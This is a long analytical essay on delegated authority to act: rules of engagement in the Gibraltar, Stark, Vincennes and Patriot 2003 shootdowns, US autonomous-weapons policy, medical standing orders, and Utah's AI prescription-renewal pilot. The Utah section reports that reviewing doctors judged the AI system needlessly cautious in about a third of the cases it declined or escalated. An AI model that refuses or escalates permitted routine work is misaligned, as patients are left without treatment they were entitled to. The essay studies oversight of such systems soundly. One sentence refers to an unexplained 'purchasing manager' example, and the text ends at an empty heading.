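In March 1988 the British authorities suspected that an Irish Republican Army (IRA) team was about to bomb a military ceremony in Gibraltar. The police commissioner's order was to protect life, foil the attack and arrest the suspects with minimum force. Soldiers from the Special Air Service had rules much like those on the Yellow Card. They could fire if they had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was about to endanger life and there was no other way to prevent it. They could skip the warning if any delay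 might lead to a death.

Their superiors told them that the suspects had probably parked a car bomb and could set it off by pressing a button. On 6 March the soldiers shot three IRA members dead, believing they were reaching for a detonator. All three were unarmed, none had a detonator, and there was no bomb in the car. Police later found the explosives in another car in Spain.

The Court accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed they had to shoot, and did not hold that the shooting itself violated the right to life. But it found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated that right through its control of the operation. The authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar when they could have stopped them at the border. They had presented guesses about the bomb to the soldiers as near certainties, and had sent men trained to keep firing until a suspect was dead. Soldiers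 with that training and information were almost certain to shoot, so the planners needed to allow for being wrong.

The vote was close. The nine dissenting judges warned against hindsight and thought the planning was reasonable. The majority had the better argument, because the planners had days to consider a possible mistake that the soldiers had to judge in seconds.

Nobody examined the planning of Clegg's patrol so closely. One MP told Parliament that the soldiers had not known they were there to stop joyriders, and another asked why. Earlier in the tour, a driver had killed a soldier from Clegg's company with a car. A patrol that expected terrorists would naturally interpret a speeding car differently from one that expected teenagers. The officers who briefed the soldiers therefore influenced their decisions, but only the soldiers went on trial over the shooting.

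### One captain who held fire and one who did not

Two incidents involving American warships in the Persian Gulf show what can happen when a captain waits too long or fires too soon. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet approached the frigate USS Stark and fired two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Stark never fired back. Iraq was not at war with the United States and called the attack a mistake. The rules in force already allowed the captain, Glenn Brindel, to respond to hostile intent, and Navy investigators concluded that he did not have to wait to be hit before firing. The Navy removed him from command and reprimanded him, and he retired.

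The Pentagon then revised its rules for the Gulf to stress that captains need not wait for an attack. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an aircraft took off from an Iranian airport used by both civilian and military planes. The crew took it for an F-14 fighter and sent several radio warnings, most of them on a military frequency that airliners do not monitor. Captain William Rogers received reports that the plane was descending towards the ship, and he fired two missiles. The plane was Iran Air Flight 655, and all 290 people aboard died. The Navy did not discipline Rogers, and in 1990 he received a medal for his service, including his command of the ship.

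If a captain counts every life equally, the certainty needed before firing depends on how many deaths each error would cause. Suppose holding fire against a real attacker would lead to 37 deaths, as on the Stark, and shooting down an airliner would lead to 290. Firing then saves lives on average only when the chance of an attack exceeds 290 ÷ (290 + 37), or about 89 per cent. If the aircraft could only be an attacker or a harmless fighter with a crew of two, the threshold falls to 2 ÷ (2 + 37), or about 5 per cent. In the airliner case, the threshold falls to about 59 per cent if a successful attack would kill 200 sailors.

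So a captain must consider what else the aircraft could be, as well as how likely it is to attack. A lower threshold for firing would have helped the Stark but would endanger more airliners, while a higher one would endanger more crews. Only better information reduces both kinds of error, and the Vincennes had some. Its computer system recorded that the aircraft was climbing while sailors were telling Rogers it was descending.

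The Navy's treatment of the captains may also have shifted the threshold. Other captains could see that the Navy had punished Brindel, who held fire, and let the captain who fired keep his command. The cases are not exact opposites, though, because Brindel lost his career partly over his crew's lack of preparation.

### Authority that begins when communications fail

Rogers could at least talk to his superiors. In *How Low Can You Go?* (Marine Corps Gazette, 2025), Major Candace Valentine, a US military lawyer, considers what to do when commanders cannot reach theirs. The article is one officer's proposal, not Marine Corps policy. In its opening scenario, a captain commanding a small missile base on a Japanese island has had no contact with headquarters for two days. A fishing trawler is jamming the radio, armed aircraft are overhead, and the Marines are receiving text messages threatening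 them with death and war crimes charges.

Valentine proposes "springing authority", which senior commanders would approve in advance but would take effect only under stated conditions, such as a sustained loss of communications. The conditions would also account for signs of enemy action and the likely effect on civilians. Junior leaders would train with realistic scenarios and help draft the conditions. The Navy already uses planned responses of this kind.

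Critics might say that junior officers lack the experience for such power, that isolated bases would act at cross purposes, or that one of them could start a war. Valentine answers that training and careful conditions would reduce the risk from inexperience, and that bases cut off without an agreed plan would act at cross purposes anyway. Valentine also argues that the proposal adds no risk of escalation beyond what the self-defence rules already create. That is convincing for actions those rules already permit, but less so for weapons that headquarters would otherwise control, and releasing those weapons is much of the proposal's purpose.

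Using lost communications as a trigger is also a problem because an enemy can cause the loss. The trawler in Valentine's scenario could activate the captain's extra powers by jamming the radio, perhaps to provoke an attack. Requiring separate evidence of hostile action would make this harder.

The same jamming would stop headquarters from withdrawing the authority. If the two governments agreed a ceasefire on the third day, the captain might not hear of it until later. Before losing contact, senior commanders would therefore need to set a time for the authority to expire and decide what the captain could still do after that.

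## Standing authority given to a weapon: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Even the isolated captain in Valentine's scenario would decide on each shot, but the US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, can fire without a human decision once its crew has switched it to automatic. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed all three airmen aboard.

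### Firing by consent and firing unless vetoed

Hawley (2017), who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies a target, but the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

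In semi-automatic mode, the operator must approve every shot, so an operator who freezes may let a real missile through. In automatic mode, the system fires based on the computer's own classification of a target unless the operator stops it, so an operator who freezes lets a mistaken shot go ahead. Switching to automatic therefore amounts to giving the machine a standing order to fire.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American missile defence system that operated briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was built to destroy warheads at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when commanders would have accepted almost any risk. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace, where mistakes are much more likely. Hawley calls its rules "brittle" because they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. When Patriot entered service in 1984, Army guidance told crews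 not to use automatic mode.

Crews began using Patriot's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War, because people cannot work through each step of an engagement before a ballistic missile arrives. The Army came out of the war very confident in the system. In 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper on the dangers of relying on automation in air defence, but the Army then cut its crews' training and experience. Major General Michael Vane later described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

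### One minute to judge the Tornado

The Tornado was returning with another aircraft to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait on 23 March 2003, and air traffic control had cleared it to land. As it descended, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading for the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. A Patriot missile destroyed the Tornado three minutes after the computer misclassified it.

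The crew broke no rule of engagement. A battery may defend itself against a missile aimed at its radar, and that is what the screen showed. The rule depended on a fact that the computer had got wrong, and each of the usual ways to catch the error was missing:

- The computer's criteria covered missiles from all over the world, including types that Iraq did not have, and a descending jet fitted them.
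- Friendly aircraft identify themselves by answering a coded radio challenge. The Tornado's encrypted reply was probably not working, and the battery lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted check.
- The battery's digital communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by voice, through a neighbouring battery, and did not know that the target was one of a pair.

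A different firing mode might not have saved the Tornado. The Cove describes an officer deciding whether to engage, while Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. In either mode, the officer had only the computer's classification to rely on, and the Army had taught crews to trust it and fire quickly. Requiring a person's consent adds little protection when that person has no independent information to check the machine against. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

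According to The Cove, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the Patriot crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path would have stopped resembling a missile's. But if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed the crew.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before any missile was fired, so they had units put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode. The computer could still classify a target and prepare to engage it, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This seemed to add an approval step while keeping most of the speed of automatic mode.

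A Patriot shot down the F/A-18 under this arrangement. Electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

The director meant to prepare for a shot and decide later whether to take it. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles and already had a target, so only the standby setting kept them from firing. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Near the expected target, the Patriot missile switched on its seeker, found the F/A-18 and hit it.

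The safeguard failed because the command "ready", which otherwise meant "prepare", meant "fire" when a target was on the screen. In effect, the director consented to the shot without realising it. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

Semi-automatic mode would have kept preparing to fire separate from firing, but Hawley considers it too slow against ballistic missiles. A safer version of the standby arrangement would have required a separate command to release the weapons, worded so that nobody could give it while only preparing to fire.

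### The proposed reprimand

An Army board of inquiry found that there had been enough evidence at the time to abort the missile after launch, and recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for not doing so.

Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and accused the board of hindsight bias. He argues that in both shootdowns the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Their commanders had encouraged them to trust the system, and most people around them believed it was more reliable than it was. Hawley also doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

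Hawley is not neutral, since the shootdowns confirmed his own warning. But a senior specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened" to Patriot in the war. It would be fairer to criticise the director for not knowing, or not remembering, what the order would do, but part of that criticism belongs to the commanders who added a manual safeguard to an automatic mode. The reprimand would have punished the last person able to stop the missile, but not the people who chose the mode or shortened the training.

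The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, responded by revoking their authority to fire, even in self-defence, which American rules normally treat as a right that superiors cannot remove. From then on, an Air Force controller had to authorise each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

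### Weapons control statuses

Armed forces also limit air-defence crews through weapons control statuses. A commander sets a unit's status in advance, based on the unit's mission, the threat and the surroundings. *Machines Under Command*, an essay in the conservative Claremont Institute's magazine The American Mind, defines the three statuses. The table applies them to the Tornado, given what the Patriot crew believed.

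| Status | When a unit may fire | Would it have allowed the shot at the Tornado? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a specific order | Yes, because the crew thought a missile was coming at them |
| Weapons tight | Only at targets positively identified as hostile | Yes, because the computer had identified the Tornado as hostile |
| Weapons free | At anything not positively identified as friendly | Yes, because the identification check had failed |

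The battery was at weapons tight. The Cove argues that it needed a stricter status because it lacked the equipment to see the wider air picture. A stricter status would have reduced the danger to other aircraft, but even weapons hold would have permitted this shot. A commander can change how much certainty a crew needs before firing, but that does not help much when the machine presents a wrong identification as certain.

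### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It replaced a 2012 version and kept that version's definition of an autonomous weapon as a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2023). Patriot in automatic mode fits that definition, although a person supervises it.

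Designers must let a weapon's commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use of force. The weapon must finish each engagement within the time and area they intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator, which is a form of escalation built into the machine. The controls must also show clearly which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take on its own, information the tactical director needed in 2003.

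The directive requires those who authorise, direct or carry out the use of a weapon to act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. Regional commanders must use each weapon in a way consistent with its design, testing and operator training. These duties extend well above the operator, but the directive does not settle how to divide responsibility when everyone involved took reasonable care and the weapon still hit the wrong aircraft.

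Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review, though not from ordinary approval. A system like Patriot would probably be exempt. The exemption makes sense because these weapons have little time to react, but supervision is also weakest when time is short.

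The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. The deadline passed in early September, but there was no sign of a published replacement by early December. The memorandum's passage on privacy and civil liberties holds commanders accountable "at every level of command", but it does not address weapons that hit the wrong target.

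Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon in June how it would balance rapid adoption against the risk of enemies manipulating autonomous weapons into attacking friendly forces or civilians. An enemy might try to deliberately create a false missile track like the one that arose by accident in 2003.

Congress may also write parts of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee's draft defence bill that would require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The bill would also require weapons to record how they select targets and the Pentagon to collect reports of failures and near misses. The article notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" still has no clear definition. Hawley had the same complaint about an earlier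 requirement for "positive human control", which in his experience often meant little more than having someone sit at the console.

### Whether the commander owns the result

The American Mind's essay proposes a simpler way to assign responsibility. Commanders should set a weapons control status for autonomous weapons, as they already do for human crews. Under this approach, a commander who sets the status to weapons free for a machine "owns the consequences exactly as" one who does so for a human crew.

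The essay accepts that machines may be bad at telling enemies from civilians, but argues that this matters only where the two are hard to tell apart. In a declared war in the Taiwan Strait, where civilian traffic would be light, a commander could let an autonomous weapon attack warships under weapons free or weapons tight. In central Tehran, the same weapon should be at weapons hold, with a person authorising each attack. Critics who don't trust commanders to make this choice for autonomous weapons would have to explain why they trust them to make it for human crews.

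The proposal has an advantage because a status is a recorded decision by a named officer, made when there is still time to think. If the Army had judged the shootdowns this way, it would have asked who put the batteries in automatic mode at least as urgently as it asked why the tactical director did not abort a missile in flight.

But the commander must judge in advance how hard it will be to identify targets, and Patriot's record shows how easily that judgment goes wrong. A ballistic missile looks very little like a fighter jet, yet the system reported a missile where none existed. Weapons hold is also less strict than the essay's Tehran example suggests, because the essay defines it as permitting self-defence without a specific order. An autonomous weapon that may defend itself can still start an attack that nobody approved if it classifies something as a threat.

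Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, raises a different objection in a 2026 paper. Patriot and similar older systems follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace why an input produced a given result. Modern AI systems learn their rules from data, and their performance can fall sharply and without warning in conditions unlike those in training. On this view, a commander who could take responsibility for Patriot's actions may have no sound basis for doing so with its successors.

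Unpredictability alone does not refute the essay's argument, because human crews are unpredictable too. No engineer can trace a soldier's decision to fire, yet commanders still answer for their soldiers. The Patriot computer's rules were traceable, but this did not protect the Tornado, because the Patriot crew could hardly examine them in one minute.

Traceable rules were more useful after the shootdowns, because investigators could see that the missile criteria were too broad and engineers could narrow them. When a learned system makes a similar mistake, its developers may be unable to tell which other situations would cause it. Commanders also have long experience of how tired or frightened soldiers make mistakes, and they can question a crew about what it saw. They have much less experience of how learned systems fail, and every copy of a system may fail in the same way.

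The group wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, so a minimum time would do little unless the operator also had independent information. The group's proposal for certification before purchase is more promising, because suppliers would have to document a system's training data, suitable uses and known ways of failing.

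Such a record would also make it fairer to blame a commander. The group's paper gives the example of an image-recognition system trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which would perform poorly over Germany or Russia. A commander who knew this and used it there anyway would deserve blame for the resulting mistakes. If nobody had told the commander, he or she should still have to explain using it, but more of the blame would belong to the officials who approved the system without finding out about this weakness.

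## Standing medical orders in the United States and Britain

A nurse cannot undo an injection, just as a Patriot crew could not undo a missile strike, but staff can usually examine the patient a few minutes later. Hospitals can therefore let nurses start treatment on authority that doctors gave months earlier, and have a doctor check the result soon afterwards.

Suppose a man comes into an American emergency department wheezing badly while both doctors are busy with people hurt in a car crash. The hospital has a standing order for wheezing adults who have a history of asthma and blood oxygen below a stated level. The triage nurse checks that the man meets these criteria and gives him a drug through a mask to open his airways. The order allows a second dose after 20 minutes.

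### What a hospital must do before a nurse can act

A federal rule, 42 CFR 482.24(c)(3), sets the conditions for standing orders in hospitals that take part in Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes. It applies whenever hospital policy lets a nurse begin treatment without a specific order from the patient's doctor, whatever the hospital calls the arrangement. A menu of treatments on a doctor's screen is not a standing order, because nothing happens until the doctor chooses, but if one item lets nurses replace a patient's potassium without asking the doctor, the hospital has to approve that item under the rule.

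The hospital's medical staff and its nursing and pharmacy leaders must all approve a standing order before anyone uses it. The three professions are likely to notice different faults. A pharmacist may spot a dangerous combination of drugs that the doctors missed, and a senior nurse may know that nobody could carry out the order on a busy night. The hospital must also be able to show that the order is consistent with nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines.

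The order must specify the symptoms, diagnoses or situations that allow a nurse to start treatment. Federal guidance also bars hospitals from requiring nurses to make clinical decisions outside their licences. The asthma order can require the nurse to read an oxygen monitor and take a short medical history. It could not make treatment depend on the nurse deciding whether asthma or heart disease is causing the man's wheeze if state law leaves that diagnosis to doctors. Whoever writes the order must base the trigger on facts that the nurse is qualified to judge.

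The nurse must enter the order in the patient's record when treatment starts, or as soon as possible afterwards. The same three groups must also review the order regularly, though once a year is enough. They consider whether the national guidelines have changed, whether the order has led to harm that the hospital could have prevented, and whether staff have followed it. If staff have not followed it, the order or their training may be at fault.

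### The doctor's signature

At 2.15 a doctor examines the man and concludes that heart failure is causing the wheeze. The doctor cancels the second dose and refuses to authenticate the first.

In American hospitals, the practitioner responsible for the patient must promptly date, time and sign each use of a standing order. The hospital must let the practitioner change, cancel or reject treatment that the patient did not need, and the record must show which of these the practitioner did.

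The nurse still had authority to give the first dose because the man met every condition in the order. But the refusal gives the next review an example of a patient the conditions should have excluded, and the hospital might add a question about heart disease. Five similar refusals in a year would suggest that the order was badly written, though a single one could be bad luck.

All this depends on the doctor having looked at the case. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency responsible for the rule, ruled out several shortcuts in a memo to hospital inspectors, *"Standing Orders" in Hospitals* (2008). A hospital cannot count a doctor's silence as approval once a deadline has passed. Doctors cannot sign entries they cannot yet read, or lend anyone their signature stamps and codes. A tired doctor can still sign entries without reading them, but has at least had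 a real chance to object.

Influenza and pneumococcal vaccines need no signature afterwards. A nurse can give them under a policy that the hospital's doctors have approved, after checking that the patient has no medical reason to avoid them. By contrast, a separate federal rule bans standing orders for restraining patients or shutting them in a room alone.

The difference makes sense. Flu vaccine rarely does serious harm, and so many patients need it that signing an order for each one would take up a lot of doctors' time and catch few mistakes. Restraint takes away a person's freedom, often over their objections, and whether it is justified depends on what the patient is doing at the time. An order that allowed staff to restrain any "agitated" patient would make it easy for an overstretched ward to justify restraining people unnecessarily.

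### The 2008 dispute over who must order first

CMS nearly ended nurse-started treatment before it wrote the present rule. In draft guidance sent out on 8 February 2008, it said that starting a standing order for drugs, even one the medical staff had approved, "requires an order from a practitioner responsible for the patient's care". Under that reading, a standing order would have saved a doctor some writing, but the nurse in the asthma case would have had to find a doctor before treating the man.

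The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits American hospitals, had just given Texas Children's Hospital a similar answer, saying it expected medication orders to be specific to each patient. The professional associations of emergency doctors and nurses wrote to protest, according to Relias Media's *CMS guidance, SIG response cast doubt about propriety of some standing orders*. One emergency doctor complained that the CMS guidance contradicted 30 years of practice.

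Children's Hospital of Cincinnati had let triage nurses offer paracetamol or ibuprofen to children in pain. When the Joint Commission's answer appeared, the hospital's executives decided that the practice broke the standard and ended it. Joe Luria, the emergency department's medical director, told Relias Media that staff had been screening for pain or fever and recording the medicine in over 80 per cent of cases, and that this figure fell to zero. The nurses could in theory have asked a doctor to approve each dose, but they would have had to interrupt triage every time, so they kept asking children about pain without giving them anything for it.

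That is one manager's account of one hospital, and it does not measure how much longer the children were in pain. Still, the treatment stopped altogether because nobody had time to carry out an approval step that had looked like a small extra precaution.

CMS withdrew the note on 24 October 2008, saying it might confuse rapid response teams, the specialists who rush to patients who suddenly get worse. Staff still had to record the order and the doctor had to sign it, but the timing of the paperwork "should not be a barrier to effective emergency response". In the same memo, CMS warned that hospitals could harm patients by routinely expecting nurses to make decisions outside their licences.

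CMS (2012) then wrote the permission into the regulations, effective 16 July 2012, and estimated that the change on standing orders would save hospitals $90 million a year. Confusion has persisted, and the American Medical Association's *Are standing orders for routine care prohibited?* (2026) treats the supposed ban as a myth that still needs debunking. It adds that Medicare may refuse to pay for a test if no doctor has evaluated the patient, or if nobody has recorded why that patient needed it. The hospital may therefore go unpaid even when the nurse was fully authorized to act.

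### The Dexter trial

The best evidence that standing orders change what happens to patients comes from a randomised trial. Dexter, Perkins and colleagues (2004), in *Inpatient computer-based standing orders vs physician reminders*, studied 3,777 patients discharged from six general medical wards of an urban public teaching hospital between November 1998 and December 1999. A computer identified patients due for an influenza or pneumococcal vaccine. For one group, it sent nurses an order to vaccinate them at discharge. For the other, it showed doctors a reminder while they were entering other orders, with the vaccine order ready to approve.

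| Vaccine | Standing order to nurses | Reminder to doctors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 42% | 30% | 12 percentage points |
| Pneumococcal | 51% | 31% | 20 percentage points |

The standing orders led to about one extra flu vaccination for every eight eligible patients, and one extra pneumococcal vaccination for every five. The computer found the eligible patients in both groups, so the gain came from changing who had to act next. Patients in the reminder group went without the vaccine unless a doctor acted, while in the other group the order already existed and the nurse only had to carry it out. Patriot's two firing modes differ in a similar way, but a mistaken Patriot shot killed people, whereas the more likely mistake in these wards was forgetting to vaccinate.

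The trial supports standing orders for quick, low-risk treatments when a computer can identify from the records who needs them and busy doctors tend to overlook them. It is much weaker evidence for the asthma order, under which a nurse must assess a sick patient, and no evidence for letting anyone adjust a heart drug over several weeks without a doctor. The trial mainly measured how many patients received a vaccine, not how many later fell ill. It also covered the same two vaccines that need no signature, so it cannot show whether doctors' signatures catch mistakes.

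Even with standing orders, more than half of the patients due for a flu vaccine left hospital without one. Some patients may have refused it, and some nurses may have been too busy to give it. An instruction to a person, unlike one to a machine, can fail because nobody carries it out.

### Patient group directions in Britain

British nurses and pharmacists who cannot prescribe may supply or give certain medicines under a patient group direction, a written instruction covering everyone with a particular condition. The government guidance *Patient group directions* (2017) lists what a direction must legally include, such as the condition, the dose, the patients to exclude and when to seek a doctor's advice. A pharmacist and either a doctor or a dentist must sign the direction, and an authorised organisation must approve it. Patient group directions differ from the American rule mainly in who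 may act, how long the authority lasts and how its use is checked.

| | American hospital standing order | British patient group direction |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Nurses and other staff whom the hospital's policy authorises | Registered professionals who have each signed the direction |
| When it ends | No fixed date, but the hospital must review it regularly | On a stated date, no more than three years after approval |
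| How each use is checked | A responsible practitioner signs afterwards, except for two vaccines | Staff keep records for later audit |

Britain therefore relies more on choosing and training the right person beforehand, and less on a doctor's signature afterwards. An American hospital that misses its annual review of an order breaks the rule, but the order stays on the ward and nurses will probably keep using it. A British direction has a fixed end date, so if a clinic forgets to renew it, the nurses lose their authority to supply the medicine. The purchasing manager's instruction to cancel suppliers' contracts would have been better with an end date too.

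If an order expires before its replacement is ready, a clinic may have to turn patients away. The Specialist Pharmacy Service, an NHS body that advises on medicines, writes templates that clinics can adopt and aims to publish each new version at least three months before the old one expires.

A professional working under a direction cannot delegate that authority. Suppose a smoker asks a pharmacist for varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. The pharmacist, who has signed the direction, takes a medical history, checks the exclusions and decides that the drug is suitable. Other customers are waiting, so the pharmacist asks an assistant to fetch the box and hand it over.

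The Specialist Pharmacy Service gives this as an example of what the law forbids. The pharmacist who assesses the customer must also supply the drug personally. The assistant could have gathered background information before the assessment or told the customer about support services. Another pharmacist, even a better qualified one, could not have taken over without separate authorisation under the direction.

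The ban applies here even though the assistant decides nothing, because a direction is an exemption from the ordinary law on prescription medicines and covers only the people whom the organisation has authorised. The ban also makes clear who is responsible for a mistake, so if the box contains the wrong strength, the pharmacist cannot blame the assistant. The drawback is that a highly trained person spends time on work that almost anyone could do.

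The law is less strict about who can give a medicine once it has been supplied. A community nurse can supply a flu drug to a care-home resident under a direction, and a trained care worker can give the resident the tablets later. But if a nurse supplies an injection under a direction, only that nurse or the patient can give it.

That restriction is awkward for mass vaccination, and newer instruments loosen it. A national protocol for flu and COVID-19 vaccines, which allowed some delegation, ended on 31 March 2026. Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Medicines Governance, PGDs and Legal Mechanisms* (2026) describes the vaccine group directions that replaced it the next day. Only a national health protection body can write a direction, and only for a vaccine in the national programme. A registered professional must assess each patient and obtain consent. If the direction allows it, that professional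 can then have someone else prepare and inject the vaccine and keep the record, but must supervise the work in person.

This rule divides the work better. The professional still decides whether the patient should have the vaccine, and a less qualified person can do the repetitive part with help close by. The pharmacist's assistant could have handed over the box under such a rule.

### When an order depends on somebody else's document

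Many medical orders refer to guidelines written by another organisation. An order can refer to a guideline as it stood on a certain date or to whichever version is current. Fixing the date may leave patients with outdated treatment, while using the current version allows the other organisation to change the order without the people who signed it noticing.

In 2025, many US states let pharmacists vaccinate people without a prescription only if a federal advisory committee had recommended the vaccine. That August, the Food and Drug Administration approved the new season's COVID-19 vaccines for older people and those at higher risk, but the committee had not yet voted on them. Pharmacists in some states therefore had no authority to give the approved vaccines without a prescription, although the state laws on pharmacists had not changed. Pharmacy chains there asked customers for prescriptions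 or held the vaccines back. Pennsylvania and several other states soon let pharmacists rely on medical societies' recommendations too.

In January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) cut from 17 to 11 the number of diseases against which it recommended vaccinating every child. It removed flu, leaving families to decide on that vaccine with a clinician. Suppose a clinic had signed an order the previous September telling nurses to give "every vaccine the CDC currently recommends for all children of the patient's age". The order would have allowed a nurse to give a child a flu vaccine in December but not to give one to the child's sister in February, even though nobody at the clinic had changed the wording.

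If the clinic had attached the September list instead, the nurse would have kept the authority, and the clinic's doctors could have decided whether to follow the CDC. But they would have needed to notice the change. With a dated list, if they missed a change like that, nurses could keep giving a vaccine after researchers had found a serious side effect.

The federal hospital rule is less fragile than the state pharmacy laws because it refers to "nationally recognized" guidelines without specifying who must issue them. A hospital could defend an order based on the American Academy of Pediatrics' advice even when the CDC disagreed, but it would have to choose between the two and justify its choice.

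In Britain, the Specialist Pharmacy Service reviews its templates when outside guidance changes in a way that matters clinically, but directions already in use do not change automatically. In June 2026 it was preparing to revise every template for the contrast agents that patients receive before some scans, because it expected new guidance from radiologists later in the year. A review can take several months, so the service may post a warning in the meantime. Having a person decide how to respond to new guidance is safer than letting the guidance alter the order automatically or go unnoticed. But several months is far too long to wait after an urgent safety warning, and a clinic would need to suspend the direction at once.

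### Utah's AI prescription renewals

People who take the same medicine for years need a prescriber to renew it from time to time, even when nothing has changed. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, handles these renewals for about 190 drugs. State and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its own requirements for the pilot, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

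The AI system asks patients about side effects, allergies, other drugs and whether the medicine still works. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It must refer a case to a doctor if the case is complex, falls outside the guidelines or involves conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

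*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026) sets out three phases for the Doctronic pilot. In the first, a doctor must approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, the AI system can send renewals directly and a clinician reviews them soon afterwards, which is similar to after-the-fact authentication. In the third, clinicians check only a random sample.

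Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the middle phase differently, with the company checking only 10 per cent of cases. If that is right, nine out of ten renewals would reach patients without a doctor's review as soon as the first phase ended.

The state has since made it harder to leave the first phase. Doctronic originally needed 250 filled prescriptions in total. It now needs 250 within each group of drugs, as well as the state's approval, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is an improvement, because a good record with birth control pills is little evidence of safety with psychiatric drugs. But 250 is still a small number for detecting rare harm. Even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could be as high as about one in 80, at the usual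 95 per cent confidence level.

### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter dated 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, arguing that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment and that without one, patients could stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years.

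The state refused the next day. It replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI system had to carry out a full assessment in every phase, and that a doctor was still approving each renewal. The doctor's approval is a good reason not to suspend the first phase, but it does not address the board's worry about later phases, when most patients may get renewals that no doctor has seen. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

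The first five months of results give some support to both sides. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. It declined or escalated the other 28 per cent, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31 per cent of these. So for every 100 requests, the first doctor questioned six or seven recommended renewals and thought about nine other requests had been declined or escalated unnecessarily. When the first doctor had asked for more information, a second usually agreed with the AI system.

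The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has started an independent evaluation. Another weakness is that the doctors judged each case on the information the AI system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor might also approve the renewal, and the figures would count that as agreement. The Patriot crew had the same problem when it could rely only on the computer's classification of the Tornado.

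The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status note from about three months into the pilot, records no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, and the office did not yet have strong evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it had been too cautious. This would spare some patients a needless delay. But tuning changes the system the doctors have been testing, so their earlier agreement with it would be weaker evidence about the new version. The state should restart the count of 250 after any substantial change.

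Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. Its 12-month term ran until October 2026. In late November, the state's FAQ still listed that end date and did not mention an extension, which would require a new state decision.

Utah has gone further with other companies. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that Nolla Health announced in October that the state had authorised its AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne. Two doctors must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, the AI system prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. A patient could use the wrong cream for several days before anyone noticed. That is tolerable for mild acne, but a weekly review would come too late for a drug that can do serious harm overnight.

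### Who answers for a wrong renewal

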